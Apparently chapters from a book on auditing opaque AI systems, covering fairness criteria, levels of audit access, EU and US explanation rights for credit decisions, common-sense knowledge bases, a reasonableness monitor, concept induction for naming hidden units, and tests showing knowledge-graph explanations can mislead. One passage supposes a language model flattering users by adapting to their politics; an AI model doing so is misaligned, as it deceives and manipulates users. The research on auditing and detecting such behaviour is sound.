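An auditor of a lending model wants to know which factors drive its decisions and whether similar applicants get similar decisions. The auditor also wants to know whether the model uses a forbidden factor, such as race, or a stand-in for one, such as a postcode where most residents belong to one group.

"Like cases alike" can be written as a formula. Popoola and Sheppard give the usual version, called individual fairness:

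d(f(x), f(x′)) ≤ L · d(x, x′)

The difference between two applicants' scores may be at most L times the difference between the applicants, and somebody has to choose how to measure how different the applicants are. If the measure ignores sex, two applicants who differ only in sex count as identical and must get the same score. If it includes postcode, the model may score applicants from two neighbourhoods differently and still meet the limit.

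Other criteria compare groups. Suppose a lender receives 100 applications from each of two groups:

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Would repay | 60 | 40 |
| Approved, of those who would repay | 54 (90%) | 36 (90%) |
| Approved, of those who would not | 4 of 40 (10%) | 6 of 60 (10%) |
| Approved overall | 58% | 42% |
| Repay, of those approved | 93% | 86% |

The lender can correctly say that the second and third rows satisfy a criterion called equalised odds, and a critic can correctly say that the fourth violates statistical parity, which requires equal approval rates. Popoola and Sheppard note that these two criteria and calibration (scores that match real repayment rates) cannot all hold when the groups repay at different rates, so an auditor has to choose a criterion before looking at the results. In practice she also has to estimate the second and third rows, since nobody finds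 out whether a refused applicant would have repaid.

### Why one explanation cannot establish fairness

Suppose a lender refuses applicants from group A if their credit history is shorter than two years, and applicants from group B if it is shorter than four. A woman from group B with three years of history is refused, and the lender gives "length of credit history" as the reason. The reason is true, and with another year of history she would have got the loan. But an applicant from group A with the same three years of history was approved, and she can't learn that from her explanation, because someone has to compare the two cases to find it.

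The counterfactuals for the law students' grades had the same limitation. Those for the white students never mentioned race, although the network used it. Evidence about the population is also limited, since equal approval rates for both groups would not show that the lender had read this woman's file correctly.

Equal outcomes can also hide unequal treatment. Popoola and Sheppard describe two loan applicants who differ only in their protected group. The model approves both, but it penalises one more for her debts and counts the other's income more in his favour. An auditor who looked only at approvals would find nothing wrong. Popoola and Sheppard argue that post-hoc explanations can never certify that a model reasons the same way about both groups, because without assumptions about causes, past records cannot show what would have happened to a person from the other group.

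This is convincing for explanations computed from past records. But an auditor who can edit an application and resubmit it can see directly whether changing the recorded sex changes the score. The edit leaves the rest of the file unchanged, however, including details such as a career break to look after children. If the model penalises career breaks, it can still disadvantage women without using the field for sex. To find such stand-ins, the auditor needs to know which group each applicant belongs to, and then test how well each factor predicts the group and how much it affects decisions.

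The source of an explanation matters as well, since an owner who controls the explanations can make an unfair model look fair.

### What each level of access permits

*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell et al., 2024) distinguishes black-box access (queries only), white-box access (the weights and internal numbers, with permission to retrain the model) and outside-the-box access (training data, code, documentation and internal test results). Partial forms of access lie between the first two. Auditors may also be able to query the model and receive explanations from its owner, which is common for lending models.

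| Access | What an auditor of a lending model can do | What she still cannot establish |
|---|---|---|
| Queries only | Submit invented or edited applications and compare the results | That no untested application would go wrong |
| Queries and explanations | Check whether changing a stated reason changes the decision | That the reasons hold for other applicants |
| Weights and internal numbers | Compute gradients, probe for concepts, retrain parts of the model | Why the developer chose this data and design |
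| Training data and records | Trace a fault to the data or to a decision by the developer | How the model behaves, unless she can also query it |

An auditor can learn a good deal about ordinary cases by querying the model. Suppose she draws 3,000 applications at random, submits each one twice with only the applicant's sex changed, and gets the same decision both times in every case. If changing the sex altered the decision in 0.1% of applications, the chance of seeing no difference would be 0.999³⁰⁰⁰, or about 5%. She can therefore be fairly confident that the true share is below 0.1%. At a lender with a million applications a year, a share below 0.1% could still affect nearly a thousand people.

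Casper and colleagues argue that querying a system can show that a failure exists but cannot rule failures out, because there are too many possible inputs to test. Auditors have to guess which inputs matter and can easily miss rare failures. Explanations computed from queries alone are often misleading, and finding a fault by querying gives little indication of how to repair it.

An auditor with access to a model's internals can look for stronger evidence. Casper and colleagues use the example of a language model that might flatter users by adapting to their politics. An auditor who can only query the model can collect conversations in which it doesn't do so. If an auditor with access to the internals can also show that no classifier can tell from the model's internal numbers whether the user is conservative or liberal, she has a better reason to think it never will. She could use the same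 test to check whether a lending network contains information about an applicant's sex. Not finding any would be evidence that the network doesn't use sex, but finding some wouldn't prove that it does, because a network may contain information it doesn't use. Casper and colleagues acknowledge that such methods are imperfect and still under development.

Records can help an auditor decide what to investigate. Researchers studying pneumonia detection could explain their network's drop in accuracy largely because they knew which hospital each X-ray came from and how common pneumonia was there. An auditor with only the finished network and unlabelled X-rays would have had to guess the cause.

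Not everyone agrees that queries are inadequate. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) argues that query access is the minimum for an informative audit, and stresses that query results, unlike documents, are guaranteed to be true of how the system behaves. It leaves open when an auditor needs more. In mathbabe's *Black box auditing is fine* (2024), a practising auditor who works with query access was unimpressed by the paper from Casper and colleagues, and attributed its conclusions to academics writing about work that mostly happens outside universities.

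The two sides disagree partly because they have different kinds of system in mind. Casper and colleagues are mainly concerned with large general-purpose models, where one rare failure could be serious. For a loan form with 20 fields, an auditor can test a large share of the realistic applications, and she may learn most of what she wants to know about the model's behaviour from queries. She can't learn from them why the lender included postcode, or whether its staff had already reported a problem with it.

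Developers limit auditors' access partly because they fear that an auditor could leak the model, which would expose trade secrets and might let others misuse it. Casper and colleagues point out that an audit could also reveal poor performance, weaknesses or careless management, which could damage the company's reputation or make it legally liable. As of early 2024, all publicly known outside audits of the most advanced systems had used only queries.

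To reduce the risk of leaks, a developer can let auditors run tests on its own servers without giving them a copy of the weights, or give them a mock version of the model and data so they can prepare tests for the real one. Auditors can also work at the company's premises, as nuclear inspectors do, under contracts that penalise disclosure. These measures don't remove developers' worries about reputation and liability, so Casper and colleagues doubt that developers will grant wider access unless the law requires it. They also warn that a weak audit can be worse than none because it gives the public false confidence.

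### The European right to an explanation

Article 15(1)(h) of the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people a right to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in certain automated decisions about them. The EU's Court of Justice (CJEU) interpreted this phrase in February 2025, in a case that began when an Austrian mobile operator refused a customer a contract because of an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria. The contract would have cost €10 a month, according to SCL's *CJEU rules that data subjects are entitled to explanations* (2025).

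The court's press release, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), states that the explanation must enable the person to understand and challenge the decision. According to MLex's summary of the ruling, *Individuals must get understandable information on credit-score workings, top EU court says* (2025), the company has to describe the "procedure and principles" so that the person can understand which of their personal data it used. It does not have to hand over the algorithm. If it believes the information includes a trade secret, it must submit the matter to an authority or court, which weighs the interests on both sides.

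Dun & Bradstreet only supplied the score, and the phone company refused the contract. This difference became less important in 2023, when the court held in an earlier case that a credit score itself counts as an automated decision if another company "draws strongly" on it to decide whether to enter into a contract, as Arthur Cox's *How much information needs to be provided to data subjects* explains. Without that ruling, Dun & Bradstreet could have said that it had decided nothing, and the phone company could have said that it did not know how the score worked.

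Article 86 of the EU AI Act gives a person affected by a significant decision the right to ask the organisation that used the AI system for a clear and meaningful explanation of the system's role and of the decision's main elements. The right covers decisions based on the output of most of the high-risk systems listed in the Act, including those that assess creditworthiness. Unlike the GDPR's rule on solely automated decisions, it also covers decisions an officer makes with a model's help. It applies only where EU law does not already provide such a right.

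The Act originally set 2 August 2026 as the starting date. The National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026) that an amending law had postponed the duties for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028. Article 86 is in a different chapter from those duties but depends on the same classification of high-risk systems. It is therefore unclear whether a refused applicant can use Article 86 before the new dates, so the GDPR is the safer basis for a request for now.

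### The American duty to give reasons

In the United States, the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and its implementing rule, Regulation B, require lenders to give specific reasons when they refuse credit. According to Shanklin and colleagues, legislators expected lenders to discriminate less if they had to explain themselves, and wanted applicants to be able to correct errors or improve their applications.

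The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's official commentary on the rule, *Comment for 1002.9*, requires that the reasons a lender gives "relate to and accurately describe the factors actually considered or scored". A lender that uses a scoring system must disclose every principal reason, even one the applicant would find puzzling, such as the age of a car. The rule sets no number of reasons, but according to the commentary, more than four are unlikely to help. The lender need not explain how a factor counted against the applicant, so it can simply list "length of residence", but it must tell her more than that it consulted a credit report.

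In 2022 the bureau issued a circular confirming that the duty applies in full to decisions made by complex algorithms, and it later issued another on the use of sample forms. The CFPB's *Withdrawn Guidance* lists both as withdrawn on 12 May 2025. Shanklin and colleagues point out that the statute and the official commentary did not change. A lender still can't excuse a vague or false reason by saying that its model is too complex to explain.

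A later rule change affects auditors more than applicants. Cooley's *CFPB Finalizes Significant Changes to Regulation B* (2026) reports that a final rule published on 22 April 2026, effective 21 July, removed the "effects test" from Regulation B. Under that test, a neutral policy could be unlawful because it affected groups unequally. Treating applicants differently because of a protected characteristic is still prohibited. Consumer Finance Monitor's *CFPB's Final Rule Recalibrates Fair Lending Enforcement* (2026) adds that the effects test still applies to many home loans under the Fair Housing Act, and under some state laws. For a credit card or a personal loan, a gap in approval rates between groups now carries less weight under federal law, so evidence about how the model treats individual applicants matters more.

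### A refused loan with two main reasons

The official commentary accepts more than one way to choose the principal reasons. A lender may compare the applicant's points on each factor with the average for applicants who only just passed, or with the average for all applicants. Suppose a lender's pass mark is 80 and an applicant scores 65:

| Factor | Applicant | Average, just passed | Shortfall | Average, all applicants | Shortfall |
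|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Length of credit history | 20 | 25 | 5 | 42 | 22 |
| Use of existing credit | 15 | 30 | 15 | 28 | 13 |
| Payment record | 30 | 27 | none | 35 | 5 |
| Total | 65 | 82 | | 105 | |

Her main problem is how much of her existing credit she uses if she is compared with people who just passed, but her short credit history if she is compared with everyone. The model is a simple sum with no hidden interactions, so the two answers differ only because the comparison groups do. With a complex model, the choice of explanation method can cause further disagreement.

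The lender may use either method. If it lists two reasons, the conflict largely disappears, because both methods rank the same two factors highest. A notice with only one of them would be harder to defend, since the lender is not allowed to omit a principal reason. But even a notice with both could lawfully read "length of credit history; use of existing credit", without telling her that 15 more points would have been enough. The lender would help her more by stating that she would have passed with 30 points for credit use, and what level of use earns them.

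Leonelli holds that a decision is contestable when the affected person can examine its reasoning, identify a specific point of disagreement and base a challenge on it. He argues that someone who challenges a LIME or SHAP explanation is challenging only an approximation of the model. This is true of disputes about how much a factor counted, but applicants can often dispute the data instead. Suppose the lender counted one of an applicant's card balances twice. The correct figure would earn her 32 points for credit use instead of 15, which would raise her total to 82, enough to pass. She can prove the mistake with a bank statement, whichever method the lender used to choose the reasons, provided that the notice mentioned credit use.

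She could also object if the lender cited a factor that it never scored. She can't show from the notice that the lender gives credit history too much weight, or that it treats her group worse. In the EU she could ask for more information, including which of her data the lender used and by what procedure. If the lender claimed trade secrecy, an authority or court would have to consider the claim.

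An auditor should request the application exactly as the model received it, the version of the model that scored it, both sets of averages, and the lender's written rule for choosing reasons, including the date the lender adopted it. She can then recompute both rankings and resubmit the application with one factor changed at a time. If the lender uses SHAP or a similar method, she also needs to know which reference applicant the method compares people with.

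To judge the lender's practice and not just this refusal, she should ask for the same material on every application, including approved ones, over a period such as a year. It should include group membership where the lender may lawfully hold it. She can then compare applicants with similar files across groups and count how often the two methods disagree about the main reason. The choice of method matters little if they disagree in 2% of refusals, but if they disagree in 40%, many applicants are trying to improve a factor that ranked first only because of the average the lender chose.

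## Can common-sense knowledge reveal errors in a black box?

An analyst who can't inspect a model's internals or query it can still notice when its output makes no sense. If a street camera's software reports that a wall is crossing the street, she doesn't need the training data or a heat map to know that the report is wrong. But she can't read thousands of outputs a day, so researchers have tried to give programs enough common-sense knowledge to catch such errors.

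### How people have written common sense down

John McCarthy, a founder of artificial intelligence, set the goal in his 1959 paper *Programs with Common Sense*. He defined a program as having common sense if it works out for itself enough of the immediate consequences of what it is told and what it already knows (quoted by Ontolog Forum). For example, a program told that the kitchen is on fire should conclude that the toaster is in danger. To do so, it must already know that toasters are usually in kitchens, and somebody has to supply such facts.

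In the 1980s the Cyc project began writing them by hand as axioms, statements in formal logic from which a program can derive others. An axiom about races might read

for every x: if x can run a marathon, then x is animate

Cyc groups its axioms into modules called microtheories, including one for sports. It answers no to the question "Can the Earth run a marathon?" and can show part of its reasoning, which is that the Earth is not animate. A reader with some training in logic can follow this. But Cyc belongs to a company, which claims to have built the broadest and most complete store of its kind. Shen and Kejriwal (2020) point out in *A Data-Driven Study of Commonsense Knowledge using the ConceptNet Knowledge Base* that outsiders can hardly check this claim.

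ConceptNet is free and much simpler. It grew out of Open Mind Common Sense, a project that the MIT Media Lab launched in 1999, and it draws on volunteers, expert-made resources and online games that get players to state obvious facts. It is a knowledge graph, which stores facts as triples that anyone can read and dispute. Each triple links two things with one of 49 relations, as in (toaster, found in, kitchen).

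The store is large but holds little detail about the average item. Shen and Kejriwal took a random sample of 4 million triples. More than a million used the relation "related to", which records only that two things are connected in some way. Just 2,146 recorded what something is capable of, and 72 what something is not capable of. People seldom state that dogs can walk, and even less often that walls can't. The sample contained 3.9 million different items, so an average item appeared in about two triples.

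Shen and Kejriwal also converted these triples into lists of numbers, a common way to feed a knowledge graph to a learning system, and tested how well a program could work with the triples' meaning in that form. Facts about what people want were almost indistinguishable from facts about what they don't want, although a classifier could learn to separate them. A program that compares the numbers instead of reading the triples could therefore get a fact backwards.

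ATOMIC, another public collection, deals mainly with people and events. Its entries are if-then statements, such as "if someone compliments a friend, the friend will probably be pleased". The CommonSense Knowledge Graph combines ConceptNet, ATOMIC and five other sources, and has more than 2 million concepts.

A language model can also supply common-sense knowledge on almost any subject. Oikarinen and colleagues got better lists of visual features for their concept bottleneck models from GPT-3 than from ConceptNet. But a language model can also be wrong, as when GPT wrote for Rajani and colleagues that knitting is the only thing that is relaxing, and it contains no list of statements that someone could check and correct.

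| Source | Typical entry | Coverage | Noise | Readability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cyc | Whatever can run a marathon is animate | Broad, by its owner's account | Probably low, but hard for outsiders to check | Requires some logic |
| ConceptNet | (toaster, found in, kitchen) | Millions of facts, but few about any one thing | Many vague relations | Easy |
| ATOMIC | If X compliments Y, Y is pleased | People and events more than objects | Many entries hold only usually | Easy |
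| Language model | An answer to a question | Almost any subject | Fluent falsehoods | Easy for each answer, but no list to inspect |

### A reasonableness monitor

Leilani Gilpin, then at MIT, built a program that uses common-sense knowledge to check the output of another system, which it treats as a black box (Gilpin, 2019, *Monitoring Opaque Learning Systems*). The program needs only a sentence describing the output, so it could in principle check a vendor's secret model.

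Given the sentence "a wall crossing the street", a simple pattern-matching program first splits it into an actor (a wall), an action (cross) and an object (the street). It would also record any context, such as "in a storm". The monitor then looks up relevant facts in ConceptNet and adds them to its record of triples.

Next it assigns the verb to one of a small set of basic actions, which Gilpin took from the work of the AI researcher Roger Schank in the 1970s. "Cross" becomes MOVE. This saves a great deal of work, because the monitor then needs rules only for the basic actions and not for every verb in the dictionary. The rule for MOVE is

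MOVE is reasonable if the actor is animate, or if something propels the actor

Another basic action, INGEST, covers eating and drinking, and its rule requires the food or drink to enter through the actor's mouth or stomach.

A reasoning program applies the rules and records which ones it used. Under the MOVE rule, a wall crossing the street is unreasonable because a wall isn't animate and nothing in the sentence propels it. A tree can't move by itself either, but the monitor classifies "A tree hits a car in a storm" as reasonable because a storm can propel a stationary object. The monitor then turns the record of rules into an explanation in English, in this case that a tree can't propel anything on its own but a storm can set it moving.

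Gilpin applied the same design to the plans of a self-driving car, with rules from a driving handbook. If the car plans to move while a pedestrian is in the road, the monitor labels the plan unreasonable and gives the pedestrian as the reason. An engineer can replace the rules with another place's rules. For example, turning right at a red light is legal in Massachusetts, but most intersections around Boston forbid it.

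Like MYCIN's rule traces, the monitor's explanation is faithful because it cites the rules that produced the verdict. But it explains the monitor's verdict, not the black box's decision. Suppose a faulty sensor makes the car wait at a green light while a pedestrian happens to be crossing. The monitor will report that waiting is reasonable because of the pedestrian. This justifies waiting, but an engineer who mistook it for the cause of the car's decision would not look for the fault.

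### What the evaluation covered

Gilpin had no deployed system to monitor, so she wrote the test cases herself, drawing on interviews with potential customers. One set had 100 scene descriptions, half of them reasonable and half not. The other had 24 driving situations, covering every combination of four traffic light states (red, yellow, green or none), three motions (forward, turn or stop) and the presence or absence of a pedestrian.

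The monitor judged all 24 driving cases correctly. Gilpin says this makes sense with so few rules and combinations, and expects that more complex rules on a working vehicle may lower the accuracy. The result shows that the program applies its rules as intended, but the same person supplied both the rules and the right answers. Gilpin gives no accuracy figure for the 100 descriptions, which are a harder test because the monitor depends on ConceptNet's facts and on a parser that has to process ordinary English.

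She also asked 100 crowd workers to rate 40 of the explanations from 1 ("not convincing") to 5 ("very convincing"), and the average rating was 3.94. Explanations of reasonable verdicts scored slightly higher than explanations of unreasonable ones, and explanations of scenes scored slightly higher than explanations of driving, but neither difference was statistically significant. The ratings measure plausibility, and the study did not test whether the explanations helped anyone find an error. In the experiments with crowd workers and fraud analysts, how much people liked an explanation poorly predicted whether it improved their decisions.

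ConceptNet's thin coverage would cause trouble outside a prepared test. Suppose a camera reports a delivery robot crossing the street. A robot isn't animate, so the monitor needs the fact that a motor propels it. If ConceptNet lacks that fact and the monitor treats missing facts as false, it will flag an ordinary sight. If it treats missing facts as unknown, it may accept a report of a wall crossing the street, because hardly any triples state what things can't do. A designer can reduce the problem by reasoning from categories (a wall is a structure, and structures aren't animate), but each category then needs its own exceptions.

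Gilpin planned to try the monitor on a small robotic racing car, to have it learn rules automatically, and eventually to work with vehicle engineers and a safety driver. She also considered applying it to a program that captions images, but saw that the monitor could not check whether a caption fits its picture, because it has no access to the picture. It would accept "a cat on a sofa" as reasonable even if the photograph showed a dog.

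### Believable errors and odd truths

How much such a monitor could help depends on how many errors look absurd and how many correct outputs look odd. Suppose a system produces 10,000 outputs, of which 200 are wrong. Common sense would object to 80 of the wrong ones. The world is also full of odd events, so it would object to 3% of the 9,800 correct ones:

| | Monitor flags it | Monitor accepts it | Total |
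|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | 80 | 120 | 200 |
| Correct | 294 | 9,506 | 9,800 |
| Total | 374 | 9,626 | 10,000 |

The monitor flags 374 outputs, of which 21%, or about 80, are errors. A random sample of 374 outputs would contain only seven or eight. At five minutes per check, the analyst needs about 31 hours to review the flagged outputs. The other 120 errors are among the outputs the monitor did not flag, where the error rate has fallen only from 2% to 1.2%, so she would be wrong to treat those outputs as checked.

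The flags also become less useful as the system improves. If the vendor halves the number of errors, and the same share of the remaining errors look absurd, the monitor flags 40 errors and 297 correct but odd results. Only about 12% of its flags are then errors, and an analyst who finds nothing wrong in about seven out of eight cases may stop checking carefully.

The 294 odd truths may still be worth the analyst's time. DARPA's intelligence analyst was looking for activity that deserved investigation, which is often unusual activity. The wall crossing the street might be a section of a prefabricated house on the back of a truck. If the software silently discards whatever the monitor rejects, it deletes that observation, which may be the one she most needs. It would be safer to put flagged outputs in a separate queue, marked as either mistaken or strange, and let her look at the picture.

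A monitor would flag nothing for many classifiers. "This patient has pneumonia" is a reasonable sentence about almost anyone who has had a chest X-ray, so a monitor would accept it whether the network had relied on the lung or on the metal token. It would also accept the rejection of an insurance claim. Monitors suit systems that produce free descriptions or combinations of labels, where an error can yield something impossible, such as a six-year-old with 20 years of driving experience.

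Common sense would object to the token itself, but for that the analyst first needs the network's reasons in words.

### Describing a group of errors

*Concept induction* is a method for finding words that describe one group of examples and not another. It needs a set P of positive examples, a set N of negative ones, and a body of background knowledge K. It searches for a description E such that

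K implies E(p) for every p in P, and K does not imply E(n) for any n in N

Suppose the positive examples are one picture of a truck and one of a bus, and the negative examples show a tree and an empty road. The background knowledge states that trucks and buses are vehicles. The method can then return "vehicle", although nobody labelled any of the pictures with that word. If no description separates the two groups perfectly, the method returns the best approximations it finds.

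Widmer, Sarker and colleagues (2022) used Wikipedia's categories as background knowledge in *Towards Human-Compatible XAI*. Volunteers maintain these categories, and some form loops, making a category a subcategory of itself. The researchers wrote a program to break the loops, which left a hierarchy of 1,860,342 concepts. The hierarchy contains taxonomic knowledge, such as "cats are mammals", but nothing about what walls can do.

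They tested whether the resulting descriptions help people understand a classifier's mistakes. The classifier sorted photographs into scenes such as kitchens, using a list of the objects in each photograph. It might mistake an office with a microwave for a kitchen. For each kind of scene, concept induction compared two groups of photographs, such as those the classifier had mistaken for kitchens and those it had correctly judged not to be kitchens. It produced up to seven concepts that were more typical of the first group than of the second. One hundred people saw the concepts and both groups, and had to decide which group the concepts described.

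People did clearly better than chance. The researchers measured performance by d′, which is 0 for guessing and 2 for about 84% correct if someone favours neither answer. Concept induction's lists gave values between 1.7 and 2.1. Lists written by people gave higher values in all four comparisons, from 3.1 upwards. The program tended to choose abstract concepts, so the researchers had removed the most abstract ones before the test.

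This could help a developer find out what known errors have in common. It can't find the errors, because someone has to sort the images into right and wrong before the program can compare them. The classifier was also an easy case because it was a weighted sum over named objects rather than a deep network working on pixels.

### Naming hidden units

Concept induction can also describe what a single unit inside a deep network responds to. The positive examples are images that activate the unit strongly, and the negative examples are images that barely activate it. *On the Value of Labeled Data and Symbolic Methods* (Dalal, Rayan and colleagues, 2024) does this for a network that sorts photographs into ten kinds of scene, such as bathrooms, streets and skyscrapers. It studies the 64 units in the layer just before the output.

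The researchers ran 1,370 photographs through the network. For each unit, they counted images as positive if they produced at least 80% of the unit's highest value, and as negative if they produced at most 20%. People had already listed the objects in every photograph, and the researchers linked these objects to the Wikipedia hierarchy of about 2 million classes. The network never received the lists. For unit 1, the best description was "crosswalk".

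The program ranks descriptions by

coverage = (positive images that fit + negative images that don't fit) / (all images in both sets)

"Crosswalk" had a coverage of 0.994, but this isn't conclusive, because coverage also counts the images a description correctly excludes. If 5 images activate a unit strongly and 1,000 don't, a description that fits none of the 1,005 images has a coverage of 1,000/1,005, or 0.995. With 2 million classes to choose from, the program can also find a description that fits a handful of images by chance.

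Dalal and colleagues therefore checked each name on new images. They searched Google Images for the name, ran most of the results through the network, and counted the name as confirmed if at least 80% of them activated the unit. For "crosswalk", 165 of 186 did. They used the images they had held back for a statistical test of whether the unit responded more strongly to the named thing than to everything else. These five units show how far the names differed in quality:

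| Unit | Name | Coverage | New images of the named thing that activate the unit | Other new images that activate it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Crosswalk | 0.994 | 88.7% | 28.9% |
| 57 | Shower stall and screen door | 0.999 | 98.5% | 31.7% |
| 43 | Central reservation | 0.986 | 95.5% | 85.0% |
| 20 | Fire hydrant | 0.990 | 5.7% | 13.2% |
| 60 | Paper towels and jar | 0.999 | 0% | 1.2% |

The name for unit 60 had almost perfect coverage, but no new images of paper towels and jars activated the unit. Without the second step, an analyst would have received an explanation that seemed well supported but was useless.

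The new images confirmed a name for 20 of the 64 units, and 19 of those names also passed the statistical test. The exception was "building", whose unit responded hardly more to buildings than to other things. Even a name that passed the test can mislead an analyst. Unit 43 responds more strongly to the central reservation of a highway than to other things, but 85% of the other images activate it too, so an analyst who sees that it is active can't conclude that the network has found a central reservation. Unit 1 also responded to nearly half of the images of bushes.

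The image search also introduced errors. In the first version of the method, a search for "edifice" returned pictures of a watch with that name (Dalal, Sarker and colleagues, 2023, *Explaining Deep Learning Hidden Neuron Activations using Concept Induction*). In the later study, the crosswalk pictures that did not activate unit 1 were mostly computer-generated, whereas the network had trained on photographs.

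The 2024 study compared concept induction with two other ways of finding names: CLIP-Dissect, which uses the image-and-text model CLIP to choose among 20,000 common English words, and the language model GPT-4. GPT-4's names passed both steps for 25 units, concept induction's for 19 and CLIP-Dissect's for 8. But GPT-4 named four of its 25 units "street scene", three "living room" and three "bathroom", which are close to the network's own output classes. An analyst learns little from being told that the network recognises a bathroom by means of a bathroom unit, whereas "shower stall and screen door" gives her something to judge. Dalal and colleagues prefer concept induction because its names are more varied and its logical steps can be inspected, while the other two methods rely on models that are themselves black boxes.

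Only 19 of the layer's 64 units have a reliable name. Some of the other 45 never responded to any image. Others may represent a concept only in combination with other units, like the two in the first section that together represented "wheels". Dalal and colleagues leave such combinations to later work.

Names for single units also omit how the things in a picture relate to each other. In *Towards Understanding Deep Representations in CNN* (2024), Ferreira dos Santos and Mileo tried to add these relations. They identified the concepts that an image network responds to, then looked up relations between pairs of them in the CommonSense Knowledge Graph, such as that a wheel is part of a bicycle. To test whether the network had learned a relation, they ran pictures showing it through the network and checked whether both concepts were among the ten strongest responses.

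Only 8% to 9% of the candidate relations passed on a dataset of human actions, and 2% to 3% on a collection of small pictures of animals and vehicles. The rates are low partly because the graph and the picture collection use different words for the same relation. The test is also too lenient in one respect, because a picture of a person standing beside a bicycle would activate "person" and "bicycle" just as well as a picture of someone riding one. The relations come from the graph, and the experiment shows little about whether the network uses them.

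### From a name to an error

A unit's name reveals an error only if someone recognises that the named thing should not affect the decision. "Crosswalk" is a sensible clue for a street, but if a cow detector relied on a unit named "grass", an analyst would suspect a shortcut. She would be using her own common sense, because the hierarchy supplies only the vocabulary.

Concept induction is also limited by how the examples are labeled. It can return "metal token" only if somebody has recorded which X-rays contain one, and people who label X-rays normally record diseases. A hierarchy of 2 million classes removes the need to guess which concept to test, which was TCAV's weakness, but it doesn't supply the missing labels.

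*Understanding Contextual Bias in Agricultural CNNs Through Hidden-Neuron Concept Induction* (Dalal, Das and Akkamahadevi, 2026) applied the method to networks already suspected of relying on the background of photographs. In an earlier experiment, Dalal and others had trained networks to identify crops, weeds and plant diseases, then tested them on 20-by-20-pixel squares from the corners and centre of each photograph. Most squares contained little or nothing of the plant. On one two-class dataset, the networks still got 91% right on average, where guessing would give 50%. Unequal class sizes explained part of such results, but not all, so the networks were probably using the background.

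The 2026 study replaced object names with measurements to find out what the hidden units responded to in these squares. A program computed 338 numbers for each square, describing properties such as edges and texture, and sorted each number into a range. This solves the labelling problem, since a program can measure any image, but the descriptions are no longer in common-sense terms. A typical description is that a certain texture measurement lies between 0.105 and 0.150, and an analyst can't tell from that whether the unit is responding to soil, shadow or leaf.

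The researchers examined four types of network on five datasets. They kept a description of a unit only if, on held-out images, the unit responded significantly more to squares that fit the description than to squares that didn't, and the difference was at least moderately large. Of 48,013 pairs of a unit and a type of measurement, 13,164 (27.4%) passed. At a 5% significance level, chance alone would produce at most about 2,400 passes, so most of these associations are probably real.

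| Depth of the layer | Average share of pairs that passed |
|---|---|
| Middle | 40.2% |
| Between middle and deep | 26.9% |
| Deep | 12.0% |

Edges and two kinds of texture had the highest success rates, with edges at 64.5%. However, the researchers used a language model to choose which measurements to try at which depth, and it assigned edges and one of the textures to the middle layers only. They acknowledge that they therefore can't separate the effect of the measurement from the effect of the depth.

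If the method detected reliance on the background, one would expect more confirmed descriptions in the networks that relied on it most. The results don't show this:

| Dataset | Accuracy on the small squares, above guessing | Share of pairs that passed |
|---|---|---|
| WeedCrop | 41.1 points | 29.0% |
| OpenSprayer | 20.2 points | 22.0% |
| Cassava | 13.6 points | 19.2% |
| Sugarcane | 7.8 points | 40.5% |
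| Oxford flowers | 0.7 points | 28.0% |

The sugarcane networks had the most describable units and only a moderate dependence on the background. An agricultural analyst therefore couldn't use the share of confirmed descriptions to decide which network to distrust. She could already decide that from the simple test with small squares, which required no background knowledge or access to the hidden units.

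Dalal and colleagues state that their associations do not establish which features cause a network's decisions. They propose changing or removing an identified feature and checking whether the prediction changes. For example, if a unit in a weed detector responds to a soil texture, one could replace the soil in the photograph without changing the weed. A changed prediction would show that the network relies on the soil, which any farmer could recognize as an error.

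## Can a system decide by common-sense reasoning that an analyst can follow?

A farmer can't object to a weed detector's reliance on soil until somebody discovers that the detector relies on it. An analyst could spot such a problem herself if the system made its decisions from written common-sense knowledge and showed her which facts it had used. In some systems researchers have built to do this, a neural model uses a knowledge graph and displays the facts it weighted most heavily. In others, a logic program derives the answer from facts and rules. Both kinds show the analyst a short chain of facts, but only the logic program has to reach its answer by following that chain.

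### A neural model with a knowledge graph

In one test question, James chose not to print his cards because he wanted to be more personal, and the model must pick the type of cards he chose instead. For each possible answer, such as "handwritten", a graph-assisted model searches ConceptNet, the public store of everyday facts, for triples that link the things mentioned in the question and the answer. One part of the model turns the text into a list of numbers, and another part does the same for the triples. A final layer computes a score from both lists, and the model picks the answer with the highest score.

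Some of these models compute the graph's numbers from paths between concepts. Each path gets an attention weight, which sets how much the path contributes, and the path with the largest weight serves as the explanation. For the cards, that path was (print, antonym, handwritten), which looks like a sensible reason.

In *Learning to Deceive Knowledge Graph Augmented Models via Targeted Perturbation* (2020), Raman, Chan and colleagues tested whether such models depend on the meaning of the facts they display. They trained the models with the true graph, froze them, then corrupted every link in ConceptNet. In one version, they replaced each relation with the one a separate program rated least likely. In another, they trained a program by trial and error to swap relations so that the facts stopped making sense but the model still answered well. This second method turned the path about the cards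 into (print, does not desire, handwritten).

These are the results for a model called MHGRN on two sets of multiple-choice questions, OpenBookQA and CommonsenseQA:

| Graph when answering | OpenBookQA | CommonsenseQA |
|---|---|---|
| True graph | 68.0% | 57.2% |
| Every relation replaced by an unlikely one | 67.6% | 52.2% |
| Relations replaced by the learned corruption | 67.7% | 55.5% |
| Every link moved to an unrelated thing | 67.0% | 52.2% |
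| All but 10 links deleted | 67.6% | 51.0% |
| Model with no graph at all | 62.0% | 53.4% |

On OpenBookQA, the model with the graph scored six points higher than the one without, and it kept at least five of those points however the researchers damaged the graph. Since the model hardly needed the links when answering, most of the gain probably came from training with the graph, which may have improved the rest of the model. A path shown next to an answer is therefore unlikely to be the reason for that answer. But these scores are averages, and the damage could have made some right answers wrong and some wrong answers right. Comparing the answers question by question would show whether it did.

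The graph mattered more on CommonsenseQA. Replacing the relations with unlikely ones removed the whole gain and slightly more. But the learned corruption kept about half of the gain (2.1 of 3.8 points), though it distorted the graph's meaning just as much by the researchers' measure. The model apparently used something in the relation labels that has little to do with what they mean to a person.

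Raman and colleagues found a similar pattern in systems that use a graph to recommend films. In one system, replacing the relations lowered the AUC only from 0.9746 to 0.9745, while deleting the links lowered it to 0.902. The system relied on the links but hardly on their labels. If it explained a recommendation by saying that two films had the same director, it would probably have made the same recommendation had the graph recorded a different relation between them.

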